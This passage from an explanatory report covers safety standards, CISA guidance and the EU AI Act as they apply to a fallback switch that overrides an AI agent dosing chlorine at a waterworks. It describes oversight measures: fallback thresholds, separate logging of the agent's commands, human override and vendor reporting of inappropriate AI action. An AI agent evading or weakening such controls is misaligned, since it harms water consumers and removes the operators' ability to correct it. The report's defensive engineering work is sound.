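IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Under these standards, a protective function should be independent enough of the control system that one fault does not disable both. According to HSE's guide, if the two share a sensor, power supply, cable route or even maintenance procedure, the designers have to state how they keep them independent and account for faults that could affect both. The guide also advises against self-resetting trips unless there is good reason for them, which supports the latch in the switching logic.

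Engineers estimate how often a harmful event will occur by multiplying the control system's dangerous failure rate by the probability that the protective function fails when needed. This is valid only if the two fail independently. According to the guide, a plant should not claim that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At that rate, with a protective function that fails on 0.88% of demands, the harmful event would occur about once in 1,300 years.

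The safety switch in this example runs on the PLC that also controls the dosing pump, so it is not independent of the ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, a plant can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective function in that system, however good the hardware. With that reduction, the estimated frequency of the harmful event would be about once in 114 years. A plant that needs a greater reduction has to build a separate safety instrumented system (SIS).

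A switch credited with no more than a tenfold risk reduction falls below SIL 1, and most of IEC 61511 does not apply to it. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* covers such functions at major-hazard sites. It calls for competent people in charge, a clear specification, up-to-date drawings and records of settings, regular inspection, maintenance and testing, and control of software changes. Control and safety should be independent "wherever reasonably practicable". A small waterworks can meet this standard, even where the guidance does not formally apply.

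Neither the tenfold limit nor the PFD calculation gives a failure rate for the agent. The 11-year figure comes from conventional control systems. Retraining an agent every night can change how it behaves, so last year's failure record may not apply to it.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The functional-safety standards were written for conventional software, and the committees are still working on AI. Their first joint result, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, came out in January 2024. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2024) lists its three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The safety switch belongs to the second category. The certification company Nemko notes that the report offers guidance, not mandatory requirements.

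A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, lists the same three subjects. Part 3, which gives worked examples, was still a draft when its comment period closed on 10 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, a Serbian catalogue entry.

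IEC 61508 is also due for a third edition. A draft on BSI's site accepts Class II AI software only together with the extra requirements of TS 22440. TR 5469 puts AI technology in Class I if existing safety standards can cover it, and in Class II if it needs additional methods. The final text of Part 2 of the new edition, on hardware and systems, reached the formal approval stage on 29 May 2026, according to *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a page from DPS, Albania's standards body.

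For a plant that wants to install an agent soon, the easier, conventional route is to keep the agent out of the safety function and build the switch from fixed rules that existing standards already cover. Putting a learned drift detector inside the switch would lose that advantage.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance by CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies comes closest to describing a safety switch. It advises operators of critical infrastructure to make sure every process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. They should also set thresholds for switching back, for instance when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety.

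The agencies recommend limiting AI's direct control of equipment without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, they want points at which a person steps in, triggered by safety thresholds, a change of state or readings from alternative sensors. The hand sample after an unexplained change in dose is one such point. They are more doubtful about language models and would keep them out of safety decisions altogether.

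The more practical advice is that plants should log the AI's decisions under a separate identity, so that an investigator can later tell the agent's commands from an operator's. Plants should also add the AI's failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety procedures. Contracts should let the plant disable AI features and require vendors to report signs that their AI can take inappropriate action.

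The guidance is voluntary and gives no numbers. A works that follows it will have a threshold for falling back, but must calculate for itself whether that threshold should be 0.77 or 0.6 mg/L.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, lists high-risk AI systems, including those meant as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

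The chlorine agent may or may not count as a safety component. The Act's 2024 definition includes any component whose failure endangers health, and a bad dose could do so. But a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function. That description fits a monitoring system better than an agent that sets the dose. Another recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people from the definition of an AI system, so a switch made of fixed rules probably isn't one. A switch with a learned drift detector might be both an AI system and a safety component.

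For a high-risk system, two articles bear directly on the switch.

- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs.

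The conservative mode is a better way to meet Article 14 than a stop button that cuts off the chlorine. The feedback clause in Article 15 could apply to an agent that retrains every day on readings that its own doses have affected. Neither article sets a tolerance band or a test interval.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the firm that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The plant, as the deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. It can become subject to the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the agent.

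The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Other duties apply before then. A waterworks has to supply safe water whether an agent, a PID controller or a person sets the dose.

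### Who sets the band and answers for it

None of these documents contains the number 0.8, so someone at the plant has to choose it by combining several figures that different people are best placed to supply.

| Figure | Who supplies it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits, 0.2 and 4.0 mg/L | The works' compliance staff | Drinking-water rules |
| Largest sensor error, 0.27 mg/L | Instrument technician | Calibration records and hand samples |
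| Total delay, 30 minutes | Process engineer | Timed tests of the standby pump |
| Fastest credible fall, 0.01 mg/L a minute | Process engineer | Pump and tank data, past faults |
| Tolerable rate of spurious trips | Operators and plant manager | Replay and shadow operation |

The process engineer can then calculate the switching point and propose the band. A named manager at the works should approve it and take responsibility for it, because only the works controls all the figures. The agent's vendor has never timed the standby pump, and the operators on duty cannot be responsible for a threshold they could not change. CISA and its partners say that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and advise plants to define roles in advance to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

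The vendor is still responsible for its part, such as the agent's known failure modes, how fast it can change the dose, and what each update alters. Suppose the vendor delivers the agent with a default band of 0.6 to 1.4 mg/L, and the works accepts this without a calculation. If a pump failure then took the water below the hard limit, the works would have to explain to its regulator why it switched at 0.6 when 0.77 was required by its own figures. The contract and local law would determine whether it could recover any of the cost from the vendor.

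An approved band also needs an expiry condition. If the works takes hand samples every 14 days instead of every seven, the largest sensor error rises from 0.27 to 0.41 mg/L and the switching point rises from 0.77 to 0.91 mg/L, even though nobody has changed the switch itself. A change to the sampling schedule therefore also changes the safety margin, and should need the same manager's signature.
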